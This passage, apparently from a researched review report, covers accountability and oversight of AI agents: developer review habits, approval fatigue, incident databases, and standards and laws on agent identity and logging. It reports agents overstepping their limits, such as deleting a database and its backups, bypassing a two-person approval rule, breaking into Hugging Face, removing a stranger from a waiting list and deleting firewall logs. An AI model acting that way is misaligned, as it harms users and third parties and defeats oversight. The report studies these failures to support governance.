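- *Co-planning*: the developer and the agent draft a plan together, and the developer divides the work into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring*: the developer watches the agent work and steps in if necessary.
- *Post hoc review*: the developer reads and tests the result.

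The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after a task, so these categories partly reflect the questions. The answers still show that much of the oversight happens before an agent acts.

Developers rarely watched their agents at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agents finished quickly. One developer who saw an agent going wrong would stop it and start again, because correcting it seldom helped. Agents can now work on much longer tasks, so a review at the end may have to cover far more.

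The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, for which they relied on four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Why it saves effort | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | A plan is easier to check than code | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Test results are quick to read | The tests may miss the fault, and an agent may have written them |
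| Skimming the code and the agent's explanations | There is too much to read | An agent can explain a mistake confidently |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer would have to learn the subject first | The developer cannot recognise a mistake |

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if the agents agreed. As with AI auditors, agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct if the agents run on similar models.

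Review was hardest when developers had not written the code and so understood it only superficially. They also had to restart the review after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts developers took in review as necessary adaptations, not laziness. But these shortcuts make a record of approval weaker evidence that anyone read the code.

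The developers disagreed about how much they needed to know about the agent's work. One approved every line of code because colleagues would rely on the developer's knowledge of exactly how it worked when making decisions. Another checked the plan and the result and did not care what the agent did in between. The stakes explain part of the difference, since developers checked prototypes less carefully than code that had to fit into a larger system.

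### Approvals given by habit

Many real users resemble the accounting firm's employee who approved 400 deletions with one click. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. How closely people examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time available. The researchers warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, so a permission system should not treat it as a lasting preference. They also want systems to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended.

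Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't include enough information for the user. A request to run a program called "setup" looks routine but doesn't show what the program will do to the user's files. These reports can't be used to measure how often approval prevents damage, because users don't report damage that was prevented.

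Rules written in advance may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules participants wrote stopped fewer excessive actions than asking for their approval each time or having an AI model review each action. Yet people had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions that went ahead. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a compromise in which "Always Allow" covered only a limited area and users could add rules, such as allowing emails only to addresses at one company. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this system as with an ordinary one.

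### Who the builders think is responsible

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different teams that build agents for customers or staff. Sixteen mentioned that an agent's actions are hard to explain or trace, and eight mentioned that responsibility for those actions is unclear. Fifteen described risks that came from another team's component or that they considered outside their job. One said it was hard to work out who was responsible for a failure in a multi-agent system because different teams had built its parts. Another depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's developers did not consider a priority.

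This is the problem of many hands inside a single company, where no contract or trade secret separates the teams. It is likely to be worse between companies. The counts do not show how common the problem is, because each developer chose three of eight principles to discuss, and accountability was only one of the eight.

The developers also disagreed about blame. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if it did not work well. Another said a company should not fire an employee for an agent's mistake. The terms of service of AI coding tools tend to be closer to the first view. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that these terms give developers ownership of what an agent produces and responsibility for checking it.

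Developers mostly wanted traceability for commercial reasons. They needed to reproduce faults to fix them, and clients in regulated industries demanded a record of every step. These are good reasons for a company to keep logs, but not to share them with an injured outsider, such as the son whose file the accounting firm lost.

Developers reduced risk by requiring approval, limiting tools and replacing open-ended agents with fixed sequences of steps. These answers support the 2023 argument that more agency brings more risk. However, Lee and colleagues sorted the answers under a list of agentic characteristics, so some of the agreement between the two comes from their method. Seventeen developers worried that their controls were unreliable, often because the controls also used language models.

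Another problem arises when employees without programming skills build agents for their colleagues. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports ten interviews with people who manage AI risks in large organisations. One interviewee, who worked in health care, explained that if an employee with access to patients' records shares an agent they built, a colleague without that access can get the records through it. If the agent uses its creator's login, the hospital's logs may also name the wrong person. Nearly all the interviewees wanted an inventory of agents and their owners. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in such demands.

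### Whether organisations can name a responsible person

There is little good survey evidence on whether organisations can trace an AI agent to the person or system that started it. *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance asked organisations about this. But Strata Identity commissioned the survey, and it stands to gain from alarming answers because it sells identity software.

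ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditing, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 people working in those fields about AI systems in general. When asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of technology and 13% the head of security, while 20% did not know. Only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious incident and explain it to its leaders or a regulator. More than half did not know how quickly their organisation could stop an AI system in an emergency.

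ISACA sells AI courses and credentials, and it does not explain in its announcement how it chose the respondents or how many people declined to answer. The poll is therefore only suggestive. It also measures confidence, which may be misplaced. A better study would randomly select some of an agent's actions and time how long each organisation took to name the person responsible.

### Workplace risks written by a language model

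*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of jobs, but its risks came from a language model rather than from workers. The researchers gave gpt-4o-mini descriptions of 2,078 tasks from an American government database of occupations and asked for up to five risks for each, which produced 8,356 short scenarios. The model also rated how severe each risk was and classified it as coming from *augmentation*, where an agent assists a worker, or *automation*, where it replaces one.

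| Category | Share of scenarios | Rated high or critical | From augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions by the agent | 30.6% | 88% | 69% |
| Loss of workers' skills and oversight | 21.3% | 21% | 97% |
| Operational failures | 8.9% | 60% | 17% |
| Financial losses | 5.8% | 70% | 9% |
| Physical risks | 5.6% | 91% | 32% |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 4.2% | 89% | 26% |
| Job losses | 1.0% | 93% | 1% |

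Most scenarios in the second category describe workers who stop questioning what the agent produces. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that augmentation mainly puts workers at risk, through stress and loss of skill, while automation mainly puts their organisations at risk. The conclusion about automation is too simple, because automation also accounts for most of the job losses, which workers suffer, and most of the physical risks and discrimination, which can fall on patients, customers or job applicants.

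Forty-five workers from ten occupations rated the plausibility of a sample of the scenarios, with an average score of 4.03 out of 5. They made 450 ratings, but the sampling method (ten scenarios for each occupation) implies only about 100 different scenarios. The ratings show that the workers found the risks believable, not that they had seen them happen, and the authors warn that the percentages do not estimate how often the risks occur. The model also missed geopolitical and security risks, a category the researchers added from real incidents. Although the title mentions unaccountable delegation, none of the 15 main categories is specifically about accountability.

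### Failures in public incident records

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, used real cases. They took 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI systems. They also recorded whether a person had been involved at each step (low autonomy) or the system had taken the lead (high autonomy). Six of the failures bear most directly on control and accountability:

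| Failure | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The system goes beyond what the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has further effects | 152 | 38 |
| There is no time to stop a visible failure | 60 | 54 |
| The user becomes dependent on the system | 54 | 5 |
| Permission given for one purpose extends to others | 44 | 28 |
| Nobody can repair the harm | 42 | 20 |

In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, too quickly for a stop button to have helped. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

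About two-thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy, and many of those concerned chatbots or voice assistants, which are barely agents. The high-autonomy cases are also more recent, so differences between the two groups may reflect newer products or changes in what journalists report. Wang and colleagues checked 280 records that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study, all of which fitted the existing categories. At that rate, roughly 230 of the 2,775 records left out would have belonged in the study.

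Neither database records how much autonomy the system had, whether anyone had to approve its actions, or who was harmed. Investigators would need the first two to judge the person who approved an action.

### How the accounts compare with the theory

Practitioners' accounts give the most support to the idea of many hands. They give weaker support to loss of control, and only in the everyday sense of the term. Some developers felt they had little control over how an agent worked, but they could usually stop it and start again. These accounts provide no evidence on whether people could restrain a system that resisted them.

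Practitioners hardly mention delayed effects. The IBM developers ranked risks mainly by their consequences for the product and the business, and paid less attention to job losses and privacy. One had put off addressing the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map". This fits the prediction that slow harms are easy to overlook, but it would also fit if such harms were rare.

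Habitual approval and loss of skill are both familiar ideas. Shavit and colleagues warned about hurried approvals in 2023, and psychologists have known for decades that people lose practice when a machine does their work. Practitioners add detail about how habitual approval happens. Direct evidence of skill loss is more limited, though Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students with coding agents completed more of their initial task but understood the code less well.

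### Who was not asked

Most of the interviewees were skilled software workers who had chosen to take part, often through the researchers' own contacts. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to find oversight harder. Programmers can also use tests and version histories to check and undo an agent's work, tools that a caseworker or a nurse may lack. Few people volunteer that they asked a machine to cheat, so interviews are unlikely to reveal dishonest delegation like that found in the die-roll experiments.

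The interviews and surveys include almost no people harmed by agents they never chose to use. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed 27 experts for their professional knowledge, and the IBM developers spoke for the companies that build agents. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while testing what the booking system would let it do, and then could not restore the person's place. Researchers can find a company's developers by asking colleagues for introductions. To find people like that gym member, or an applicant whom a hiring agent rejected, they would need the service provider's or employer's records, because those people may not know that an agent was involved.

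## How the ethics and safety research communities took up the work

Practitioners said little about the slow harms that Chan and colleagues predicted in 2023. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety took more notice, though each group used different parts of the argument. Author lists, funding statements and later papers show part of how the work spread.

### A paper written for both sides

Chan and colleagues wrote their 2023 paper for FAccT readers. They used that community's abbreviation, FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), and presented their concerns as extensions of its research. For example, they linked collective disempowerment to studies of how courts and public agencies use algorithms on people with little power. They also stressed that algorithms often harm marginalised groups the most. They drew on safety research for the concepts of reward hacking, instrumental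 goals and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data and computing power used to train it.

Of the 22 authors, 14 worked at Cambridge, seven in Canada and one at Berkeley. They included people from both ethics and safety research. Shalaleh Rismani had co-written a taxonomy of social harms from algorithms, which the paper cites, and John Burden worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

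Four authors declared funding. Alan Chan received money from Open Philanthropy and the Effective Ventures Foundation, and Yawen Duan from Longview Philanthropy. All three organisations have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made preventing human extinction a priority. Some prominent ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, accuse the movement of drawing attention away from people whom AI already harms. The other two received public research money, scholarships and grants from charitable trusts. The declarations don't show whether the funding affected the argument.

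### The move to governance institutes

*Visibility into AI Agents* also appeared at FAccT, in 2024, but only three of its 12 authors had worked on the earlier paper. Four of the 12, including Chan, were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. The paper lists no funder.

Chan and colleagues now put malicious use first in their list of risks, though it had not been among the main harms they discussed in 2023. This risk included agents that might help untrained groups develop biological or chemical weapons. Many of their models for oversight came from finance and company law. The US commodity markets regulator, for example, collects identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a certain size.

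They kept the earlier concern about concentrated power and applied it to their own proposals, since identifiers and logs could strengthen the companies that control them. They also kept the concern about bias, using the example of the hiring agent. They acknowledged that people harmed by agents might be unable to act even if they knew everything the agents had done. In Bovens's terms, these people would have information but no forum that could impose consequences.

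### What accountability scholars used

FAccT and AIES have since published several papers on agents, some by the same circle of researchers. Chan co-wrote the AIES paper on incident analysis. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which appeared at FAccT in 2026, shares one author with the 2023 paper and two with the 2024 paper.

Staufer and colleagues turned the 2023 paper's characteristics of agency into tests for deciding which products to include in the index. They also mention crises of accountability and loss of control together, as dangers that other writers associate with highly capable agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for the urgent need to anticipate the risks of growing agency, and go further by opposing fully autonomous agents. Their list of harms draws on the concerns of both ethics and safety research, and includes loss of life as well as job losses and the use of people's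 data without consent.

Nguyen and colleagues start from Nissenbaum's four barriers. Much like the 2023 paper, they describe agents as systems that pursue open-ended goals over long periods with little human intervention, but they cite other work for this. They focus more on who can answer for an agent than on whether it might resist control.

### Objections to "agency" and "agentic"

The word "agency" was controversial before Chan and colleagues used it. In 2017, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio wrote that designers control how their computer systems behave. They warned of *sociotechnical blindness*, in which people come to believe that AI systems developed without human intervention. Daniel Leufer later called AI agency a myth that hides human agency and therefore human responsibility. It can hide, for example, the work of the often badly paid people who label data and moderate content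 for these systems.

Chan and colleagues agreed that these problems were real, but saw them as a reason to examine agency in software closely instead of dismissing it. The two positions conflict if "control" means the power to determine everything a system does, but not if it means the power to decide whether and how to build one. Under the first meaning, the evidence favours Chan and colleagues. OpenAI, for example, did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, though it was still responsible for running them.

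Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI agents have "agency", because philosophers usually explain an agent's actions by its beliefs, desires and reasons, and nobody has shown that AI systems have such mental states. They prefer to speak of AI agents' autonomy. Chan and colleagues had rejected "autonomy" because it combines several things they wanted to separate. Their "as if" definition of agency does not depend on mental states, but readers who see "agency" in a headline won't have that definition.

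Another objection to the word "agent" concerns marketing. Mitchell and colleagues observe that companies began to promote "AI agents" as the next big advance in late 2024, and that people now apply the term to everything from a program that answers a single prompt to a customer-support system that works through many steps. A company can benefit from this vagueness both when it sells a product and when the product fails. Nguyen and colleagues draw on research into *rationalised unaccountability*, in which organisations present AI as objective and independent of human influence to protect themselves from consequences. This is the most serious objection to the word, because some people have a motive to misuse it. A better definition would not remove that motive, but requiring companies to answer for their agents would make the claim that AI is independent less useful as an excuse.

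Some researchers now use the vocabulary but warn readers about it. In the first footnote of the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues say that words such as "agentic", "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and do not imply human-like intentions, consciousness or agency. They acknowledge that these words can mislead readers and obscure people's role. By "autonomy" they mean only automation without a human in the loop.

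### What safety researchers used

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting that May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It has a section on infrastructure and institutions for agents, and calls for ways to identify and authenticate agents so that people can trace their actions. A companion report on managing agents makes traceable identity the second of its ten principles and auditability the third. It also divides responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects and says that none of them can make agents safe alone, which is a version of the problem of many hands.

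The agenda's reasons for tracing agents differ somewhat from those in the 2023 paper. The concern in that paper was that companies would adopt agents too readily, at the expense of people with little say in the matter. The agenda instead describes doubts about reliability and security as obstacles to adoption, and presents research on them as helping innovation as well as safety. Its research priorities begin with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but also include sexual abuse images and harm to users' mental health.

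The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Delayed and widespread harms fit best under systemic risks. The report also mentions passive loss of control, which resembles collective disempowerment, but it deals mainly with active loss of control.

### Measuring the distance between the fields

Three studies have used large collections of papers to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics research are. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined who writes papers with whom. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score how much each paper discussed the other field and combined ideas from both. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the harms, methods and evidence mentioned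 in titles and abstracts.

| Study | Papers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 from 12 conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 83.1% of co-author links were within one field |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555, up to July 2025 | 95.4% neither discussed the other field in depth nor combined the two |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 from ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers |

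Roytburg and Miller collected papers by searching for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the results. To study co-authorship, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They classed 51% of these authors as mixed because their papers contained terms from both lists, so the 83.1% figure understates how much the fields overlap.

They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields and found that 58.0% of these chains passed through the best-connected 1% of authors. They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people, but the figure was still 52.9% when they randomly shuffled the field labels among the same authors, so most of this dependence would appear with any division of the authors. Their better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of pairs from opposite fields were within five co-author links of each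 other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call 95.4% of the papers disengaged, which they describe as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. But someone who proposes a new measure of fairness in lending may have no reason to discuss loss of control. Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Such attacks were more than four times as common in ethics papers (1.48%) as in safety papers (0.34%). Safety papers referred to ethics more often than ethics papers referred to safety, though usually in passing.

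The scores are also uncertain. Agreement between the researchers and the model was modest at first, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures do not measure independent agreement.

Silva and Oduro found that safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. This is partly because the definitions generally counted research on social bias as ethics. But a separate check of the vocabulary found that only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in terms of safety. Silva and Oduro argue that the prevailing definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias.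 If so, the 2023 paper's emphasis on marginalised groups is the part that safety researchers were least likely to adopt.

Catastrophic risks were also a rare topic in the safety papers. Only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Many more were about how models work internally and how to attack or train them. The true share of research on catastrophic risks is probably higher, because safety researchers also publish a lot in preprints and blog posts. Fewer than 1% of the safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% used audits, although both are important for tracing what agents do.

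Papers on agents are especially hard to assign to one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted everything at FAccT and AIES as ethics, including *Visibility into AI Agents*, despite its authors' ties to a governance institute. Roytburg and Miller included "agentic AI" and "loss of control" among their safety terms, so an accountability paper using either phrase would count as at least partly about safety.

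Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the risks that arise when many agents interact as an example of where ethics and safety research meet. They draw the ethics side from a passage in *Visibility into AI Agents* and the safety side from a long 2024 survey of problems in making language models safe. The two works share four authors, so the example may show the same people writing for two audiences.

### Citations and influence

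A citation shows that an author knew of a paper, but not that the paper changed the author's mind. Mitchell and colleagues cite the 2023 paper with approval but reject its central term. Staufer and colleagues share a co-author with the 2023 paper, so their citation is partly a self-citation. A missing citation is also weak evidence, since researchers can learn an idea from a talk or a colleague. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship partly because citations are such an unreliable sign of how a work was received, but co-authorship cannot capture a paper's influence on researchers who have not worked with its authors.

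This work's influence on the Singapore Consensus is difficult to establish. The main report cites three later papers led by Chan, including those on agent IDs and agent infrastructure, but neither the 2023 paper nor *Visibility into AI Agents*. Some influence is likely, because Chan was a contributor and Tegan Maharaj, a senior author of the 2023 paper, sat on the steering committee. But the principle of traceable identity could instead have come from security engineers, who had long wanted to trace a computer's actions to whoever authorised them. To find out, someone would have to compare the drafts and ask the people who wrote the principle where they got it.

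## How standards bodies, governments and companies took up the proposals

By December 2026, official documents recommended nearly everything the researchers had proposed: agent identifiers, delegation credentials, activity logs and real-time monitoring. Very little of it was mandatory. The European Union's AI Act requires logs for some uses of AI, but lawmakers have postponed that requirement until at least December 2027.

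### The EU AI Act

The Act covers AI systems with varying levels of autonomy and has no separate category for agents, so an agent that meets the definition falls under the same rules as other AI systems. The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The hiring agent and the benefits office's agent would probably count as high-risk, but the agents that deleted the son's file, ordered too much stock and booked the wrong flight probably would not.

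Article 12 requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to build high-risk systems so that they record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Other logs must help people recognise risks and monitor the system, a much vaguer requirement than the list of records that Ezell and colleagues want. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a harm emerges slowly, as with the hiring agent's bias.

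Regulators, but not rejected applicants, can demand these logs. A company that breaches the duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, that postponed them (summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

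The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system is already in force, because the amendment left the Act's general starting date unchanged, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. Under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This matches the weakest kind of agent identifier, because the provider doesn't have to reveal which instance is involved or who operates it.

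### Laws that come close to requiring identifiers

Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images and sound, but these only show that the content is artificial. Chinese rules in force since September 2025 go further by requiring companies that offer AI services to put their name or a code, along with a content number, in the metadata of the files their systems generate. An agent that buys a ticket or deletes a record generates no such file, so the rules do not make its actions traceable.

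American law has concentrated on who is liable. A California statute prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It also describes a presidential order from June 2026 that directs the Justice Department to prioritize cases against people who use agents for crime. The California statute would help the accounting firm's customer, who knows whom to sue, but not somebody who has yet to find a defendant.

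### The joint cybersecurity guidance

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced guidance it had written with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate published as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data.

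The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and listing it in a registry. Systems should refuse unlisted agents. An agent should pass on authority only with approval, an expiry time and a record of who gave it to whom. This record is similar to the ancestor and descendant links that Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems*. The agencies also recommend real-time monitoring and comprehensive logs, although they admit that agent logs are often huge, repetitive and badly structured.

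Two of the agencies' invented cases show how these measures can fail. In one, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the employee does not work in the IT department. The agencies therefore want organisations to deny agents write access to logs and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

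In the other case, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The agent's identity is genuine, so the records look legitimate. Even if the identifier and the log both work as intended, investigators who rely on them can blame the wrong culprit.

The guidance is general advice and carries no penalty, but lawyers at Crowell & Moring think it will raise compliance expectations (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026). If courts began to treat it as a measure of reasonable care, it could provide part of the baseline of good practice that Shavit and colleagues called for in 2023.

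### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January, and IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, updated it in June. The updated version recommends that every agent have a unique identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Under the framework, organisations should record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user, and should not let users give an agent more authority than they have themselves. They should also make sure nobody can delete records of an agent's failures.

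Under the framework, a company should also tell people on screen, when they talk to its agent, that it is an agent, instead of disclosing this in a separate document. It should give them a human contact for complaints about malfunctions or decisions. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

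IMDA includes accounts of how companies apply such measures. Dayos, an automation company, lets an agent handle 60% of its internal IT requests without an engineer. Most of these are simple, such as password resets. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. Workday, which sells personnel software, tells users that its recruiting agent is AI and gives them a factsheet listing what it cannot do, such as make hiring decisions. These accounts show that the recommendations are practical, but the accounts come from the companies themselves and include no evidence that outsiders can see the records.

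In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* extends an existing technical standard for government agencies to cover AI agents. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the addendum calls for clear human accountability and decision records that auditors can check.

### Technical standards for identity and delegation

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project at NIST, the US standards institute, to show how existing standards could be used to identify agents, link them to the users who delegated authority, and record their actions. The paper consists mostly of questions, including how to make an agent's log tamper-proof and how to connect each action to a human's authorisation. NIST received more than 600 formal responses,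 but in November the project was still only planned, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). If the project goes ahead, it will produce a practical guide that organisations can choose to follow.

The project would cover agents inside organisations and, at least at first, leave out "external agents from untrusted sources". This is a sensible place to start, because an organisation can control which agents enter its systems. But this scope excludes the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh and the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

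The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard OpenID Connect, has done the most work on delegation. Its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (ed. South, 2025) recommends credentials that name both the agent and its user, so that a service can record both. Existing standards can support this reasonably well within one company, but less well across several.

South also describes how an agent can have an identifier that can't be traced to a person or organisation. Many agents connect to tools through a common format called the Model Context Protocol. The protocol has allowed any program to register with a tool's server and receive credentials automatically, without naming a developer or organisation. The server can then recognise the program when it returns, but the server's operator has no one to contact if the program causes damage. One proposed remedy is for each program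 to publish information about itself at a web address that the server can check.

The white paper is not a technical standard. The group behind it, the OpenID Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group*, cannot write one under its charter, which leaves that work to other groups. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta sell their own systems for managing agents' identities, and South warns that these systems barely work together.

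Anyone can also submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. In March, Sharif (2026) proposed identity fields for agents in *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents*. Sharif marked the draft "Standards Track" to show its intended status, but no IETF group had adopted it, and it was due to expire in September. The method for signing bots' requests that Meunier and Major described has more support, since an IETF working group is working on bot authentication and ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests. Even a finished internet standard would be voluntary, although websites could encourage its adoption by refusing unsigned requests.

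Private certification may also push companies to keep logs of what their agents do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, requires these logs in AIUC-1, its standard for agents. A company that fails the audit does not get the certificate, which matters only if its customers or insurers ask for one.

### The ACM's brief

The ACM, the society behind FAccT, also has a Technology Policy Council, which published a brief on agents in 2026. It identified four problems, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*:

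- No court decision settles whether the model provider, the deploying company or the user is responsible when an agent causes harm.
- Language models cannot reliably tell legitimate content from malicious instructions hidden in it.
- Users usually cannot find out what permissions their agents hold, or withdraw them.
- Nobody has independently verified, on a large scale, the productivity gains that companies cite when they replace entry-level workers.

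The council recommended audit trails, standards for authentication and delegation, uniform disclosures to consumers, and guidance specific to fields such as health care and finance. The third problem especially affects delegation credentials, because a spending limit protects a traveller only if she can see and change it.

### What each document can enforce

| Document | Proposals it matches | Whom it binds | Who can inspect the records | What happens on breach |
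|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging | Log | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The company and regulators | Fine |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | Basic identifier | Providers of systems that interact with people, since August 2026 | It requires no log | Fine |
| Joint cybersecurity guidance | Identifier, delegation, log, monitoring | Nobody | The organisation and its auditors | Nothing |
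| Singapore's framework | Identifier, delegation, log, monitoring | Nobody | The organisation and its auditors | Nothing, though other laws apply |
| NIST's planned project | Identifier, delegation, log | Nobody | Undecided | Nothing |
| OpenID white paper | Identifier, delegation, log | Nobody | Whoever runs the service | Nothing |
| IETF work on bots | Signed identifier | Nobody | The website that receives the request | The website can refuse access |
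| AIUC-1 | Log | Companies that want the certificate | The company and its auditor | No certificate |
| ACM brief | Delegation, log, disclosure | Nobody | Unspecified | Nothing |

### Research and security practice as sources

Tobin South is the clearest link between the research and the standards. He led the January 2025 paper on authenticated delegation, which Alan Chan co-wrote, and then edited the OpenID white paper, to which two of his co-authors on the earlier paper contributed. Singapore's framework refers readers to the white paper for more on identity. The framework also cites Feng and colleagues for its levels of human involvement, though it has four levels and theirs had five.

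The cybersecurity agencies describe agents in terms very close to those of the 2023 paper. They write that agents pursue "underspecified objectives", act autonomously, follow goals and make long-term plans. They do not cite the paper, so they may have taken the list from it, from a later work or from common usage. Their recommendations resemble ordinary security practice, such as giving every program its own identity and as few permissions as possible. NIST's proposal likewise builds on security standards, most of them older than the research on agents.

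The EU's logging duty cannot have come from this work, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the paper on agentic systems. When security engineers, lawmakers and accountability researchers reach similar rules separately, that is some evidence that the rules are useful. It also means that a government's adoption of logs or identifiers is weak evidence of FAccT's influence.

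The origins affect what the rules protect. A company's security team wants to know which agent entered its systems and who authorised it. The joint guidance and NIST's proposal serve that purpose well, but they are written for organisations that run agents, while the accountability researchers were also concerned with people outside those organisations.

### The rights of a person harmed by an unknown agent

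Among people harmed by AI agents, a job applicant rejected by a European employer's hiring agent is in the best position to seek an explanation. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 26 will require the employer to tell her that it uses a high-risk AI system, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on one. Both provisions help her only if she knows which employer rejected her.

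Article 50 would not have helped Scott Shambaugh much, since he already knew he was dealing with an agent. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and the operator, who called the agent a social experiment, might be one of them.

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the case of a gym customer who was removed from a waiting list by another member's agent to illustrate the risks described in the joint guidance. The guidance recommends human approval before actions that are difficult to reverse, which might have saved her place. But it does not recommend telling outsiders that an agent has harmed them, or whose agent it was. Singapore's framework offers a human contact to people who interact with an organisation's agent, but she never interacted with the agent that removed her.

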